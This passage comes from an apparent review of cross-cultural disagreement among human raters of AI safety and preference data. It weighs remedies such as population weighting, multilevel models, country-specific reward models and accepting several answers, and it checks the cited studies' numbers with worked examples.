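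Researchers could adjust for each quadrant's overall severity and see which items still stand out. The comment about the Catholic Church probably would, but many borderline items might not. The adjustment would also remove any real concern that a quadrant has about every item. As things stand, the sensitive items are worth inspecting more closely, but their number is a poor estimate of how much harm a narrower group of raters would miss.

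### Models in place of raters

Recruiting raters from every quadrant costs money, so Saakyan and colleagues tested whether language models could predict the raters' answers. They trained two small models on the human ratings and prompted two others, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to answer as a person from each quadrant would.

On DICES-990 and CREHate, the models did better than a program that calls everything unsafe. On D3CODE they didn't consistently beat it, and for the two smallest quadrants in the data they did no better or worse. The measure was the F1 score, which balances how many unsafe items a model finds against how many false alarms it raises. A program that always says "unsafe" can score well on F1, reaching 0.75 out of 1 if 60% of items are unsafe. Some of the verdicts also came from only a few raters, so even an excellent model would have missed some of them. All four models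 are weak by the standards of late 2026, so the result doesn't show what the strongest models could do.

The two trained models were slightly more useful for finding items on which quadrants disagree. In a test with equal numbers of sensitive and safe comments, they scored 0.72 and 0.71, compared with 0.67 for always answering "sensitive". A developer could use such a model to decide which comments to send to more raters first, but it would miss many of the sensitive ones.

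### Remedies and what they assume

A developer who finds a difference between countries can deal with it in several ways. The table shows each one applied to the long and the short answer.

| Remedy | What happens to the two answers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight the countries | With equal numbers of users in A and B, the long answer wins with 55% | Everyone should get the same answer, and the raters resemble the users in their country |
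| Use a multilevel model | Each group's or person's estimate moves part of the way towards the overall average | The model can tell scoring habits from opinions |
| Train a reward model for each country | A gets the long answer and B the short one | Country is the right way to group people, and each has enough raters |
| Keep several acceptable answers | Both stay if most people in each country accept both | "Acceptable" means the same everywhere, and something else decides which answer to show |
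| Repair the instrument first | The developer finds out why B dislikes the long answer, then asks again | Interviews or tests can find the fault |

Weighting keeps pooled results from depending on who signed up. Petrova and colleagues adjusted the HUMAINE results so that age, ethnic and political groups counted according to their shares in the census. But weighting can't make up for opinions that nobody collected. If PRISM were weighted by population, its one Brazilian-born participant would represent more than 200 million people. Weighting also treats the labels as comparable, so any habit raters have of scoring high or low would remain in the results.

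A multilevel model can help when there is little data on each person. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimates how high each PRISM participant tends to score and how much of the scale they use, then moves each estimate towards the average for all participants. The weight on the participant's own data is

$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

where $\tau^2$ is how much participants really differ and $V$ is the uncertainty of this participant's estimate. Suppose a person seems to score 12 points above average and $\tau^2$ is 100. If $V$ is 25, the weight is 0.8 and the model uses 9.6 points. If the person has rated only a few answers and $V$ is 300, the weight is 0.25 and the model uses 3.

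The method reduced the typical error in predicting participants' scores from 25.5 points to 23.3 (8.6%). Most of the gain came from knowing how high each person tends to score. The method doesn't change which of two answers a person is predicted to prefer, except in the rare case where the person's estimated scores fall as the reward model's scores rise, so it would not change the vote on the long answer. Because it corrects for how people use the rating scale, it will, like any such correction, treat a sincere dislike of all the answers as a habit of scoring low.

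### A reward model for each country

Country-specific models would let A and B have different answers. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, trained one for each of seven countries in PRISM: Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. They started from an existing "global" reward model. To find what is distinctive about a country, they removed choices that the global model already predicted. They also gave less weight to choices that it strongly contradicted, on the theory that these are more likely to be mistakes or extreme views. In the simplest version, if the global model gives the rater's choice a probability of $p$, its weight is

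$$W = \min\left(\frac{p}{1 - p},\ 1\right)$$

Suppose the global model gives the long answer an 80% chance of winning, and 100 people in country B vote 70 to 30 for the short one. Each vote for the short answer has a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, so the 70 votes count as 17.5, while the 30 votes for the long answer keep their full weight. A model that fitted these weighted votes exactly would estimate that 63% of people in B prefer the long answer, when only 30% voted for it. If the developer also removes the choices that the global model predicted, only votes for the short answer remain, and B appears to prefer it unanimously, despite the 30 votes against it.

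Actual training falls well short of an exact fit, but the published results point in the same direction. Oh and colleagues tested the new models on choices where people in a country had disagreed with the global model. The models predicted 27% of these choices after ordinary training on the country's data, 18% with weighting alone, 63% with filtering alone, and 29% with a tuned combination. The researchers see a very high score as a sign of a skewed model. For B, however, a low score would mean that the model ignores the preference that sets the country apart.

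Across all choices from the seven countries, average accuracy rose from 58.6% for the global model to 62.1% with ordinary training and 63.4% with the tuned method. When the researchers started from Tülu 3, a stronger reward model, accuracy rose only from 62.6% to 63.0%. Much of the first gain may come from improving a weak model rather than learning what people in each country prefer. Some countries qualified with little more than 20 participants, and the researchers set aside 15% of people for testing, so the smallest test sets could contain choices from only three or four people. The researchers also warn that countries aren't uniform, and that data in English may not reflect what people in Chile or Mexico prefer in Spanish.

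*PALMs* (Dey, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained separate models for the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy on data from Community Alignment. For each choice an annotator made, a language model wrote an explanation based on the annotator's demographics and on theories of personality, culture and morality. These explanations are guesses made after the fact. If a 60-year-old annotator chose a short answer, for example, the model can always find a reason why someone of that age would prefer it.

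The resulting models predicted 68.7% of Brazilian choices in PRISM, compared with 63.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 64.2% of Indian choices, compared with 59.3%. If Dey and colleagues grouped participants by country of birth, these figures must come from very few people, since PRISM has hardly any participants born in Brazil or India. The main comparisons also omit a model trained in the same way on the combined data from all five countries, which would show the effect of separating them. All the training data was in English, after translation where necessary.

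### Keeping more than one answer

People who prefer one answer may also find another acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts about life in Malaysia. Three people judged the three answers to each prompt and could accept as many as they liked. When asked about the country's independence, for example, one person might accept 1957, when Malaya became independent, and another person might accept 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

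For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers each had the support of two or more of the three raters. Chua and colleagues argue that training on a single winning answer discards the others, and that recruiting more varied raters won't help if developers then average their judgements.

The 79% mostly reflects how generous the raters were, so it is not strong evidence of several coexisting points of view. They accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If each rater had accepted each answer with 65% probability, regardless of content, about 80% of the prompts would have had two or more majority-supported answers. When the researchers required all three raters to agree, the share was 21.5%, compared with about 18% expected on the same assumption. The raters' written reasons are better evidence. For instance, some raters accepted both a practical answer about the use of Malay in a private company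 and one that took the language's place in national identity seriously.

The study still shows that a forced choice can hide whether raters would accept the answer they didn't pick. If 90% of people in both A and B would accept either length, the split over the long answer is a mild difference in taste, and a developer can choose on other grounds. If most people in B would reject the long answer, the conflict is real. Asking "is this acceptable?" as well as "which is better?" would distinguish these cases, provided raters in both countries are about equally willing to call things acceptable.

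### Repairing the instrument first

All these methods depend on the labels being valid, so Ghafouri and colleagues' argument that validity comes before aggregation applies here too. Suppose translation made the long answer a third longer in B's language and added some clumsy repetition. Weighting would then balance A's opinion of one text against B's opinion of another. A country-specific model would be trained to give people in B short answers, when they only wanted a better translation. Correcting the text and asking 30 people in B again would cost far less than training and maintaining a separate model.

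Some differences will remain no matter how much the developer works on the wording. The developer then still has to choose between the other remedies, but with a better understanding of what the labels mean.

### Individuals, countries and particular items

There is a good case against using country labels at all, because a model that treats everyone in a country alike would often be wrong about the person using it. In D3CODE, individuals accounted for far more of the variance in scores than countries did. Raj compared PRISM participants' scoring habits with six characteristics, including region, and only one link, with gender, remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Gender explained less than 2% of the variation in how high participants' scores were.

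How much a country label helps depends on the size of the gap. The table shows how many people would get their preferred answer if A and B had equal numbers of users.

| Share preferring the long answer | Same answer for everyone | One answer per country | Each user chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in A, 30% in B | 55% | 75% | 100% |
| 55% in A, 45% in B | 50% | 55% | 100% |

Separate answers for the two countries clearly help when the gap between their preferences is large, but achieve little when it is small. In that case, the developer would do much better to let users choose how long their answers are. Safety labels are harder to personalise this way, because a remark can hurt people other than the user who asked for it.

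Cultures can differ little on average and still differ a lot on particular items. If two countries agree on 95 comments out of 100 and differ by two points on the other five, the average gap is 0.1 points. The multilevel model of the eight datasets has a term for each zone's general tendency but not for its reaction to particular items, so its small effects don't rule out large differences on some of them.

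*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) shows that two groups can produce the same overall ranking while disagreeing on individual labels, though it compares experts with crowd workers rather than people from different countries. Two people from each group compared the same pairs of model answers. In the 2,885 cases where both members of each group agreed with each other, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet both groups' labels ranked the six models in the same order. With ten models, Jha estimates an 86% chance that changing the group would change the ranking.

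Rater error alone could produce the 9.2%, even if experts and crowd workers had the same tastes. If every rater in both groups had an 80% chance of choosing the better answer, the two pairs of raters would contradict each other in 11% of the cases where each pair was unanimous. But a reward model is trained on individual labels, so it can learn such reversals even when the ranking of models looks stable.

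Country labels are most useful for finding items that may need more raters. The split over the Catholic Church comment was 5 of 5 against 0 of 8. Chance would rarely produce such a split on any one comment, but it might well produce one somewhere among thousands. Having another 20 people from each of the two quadrants rate the comment and say who it offends would show whether the disagreement is real.
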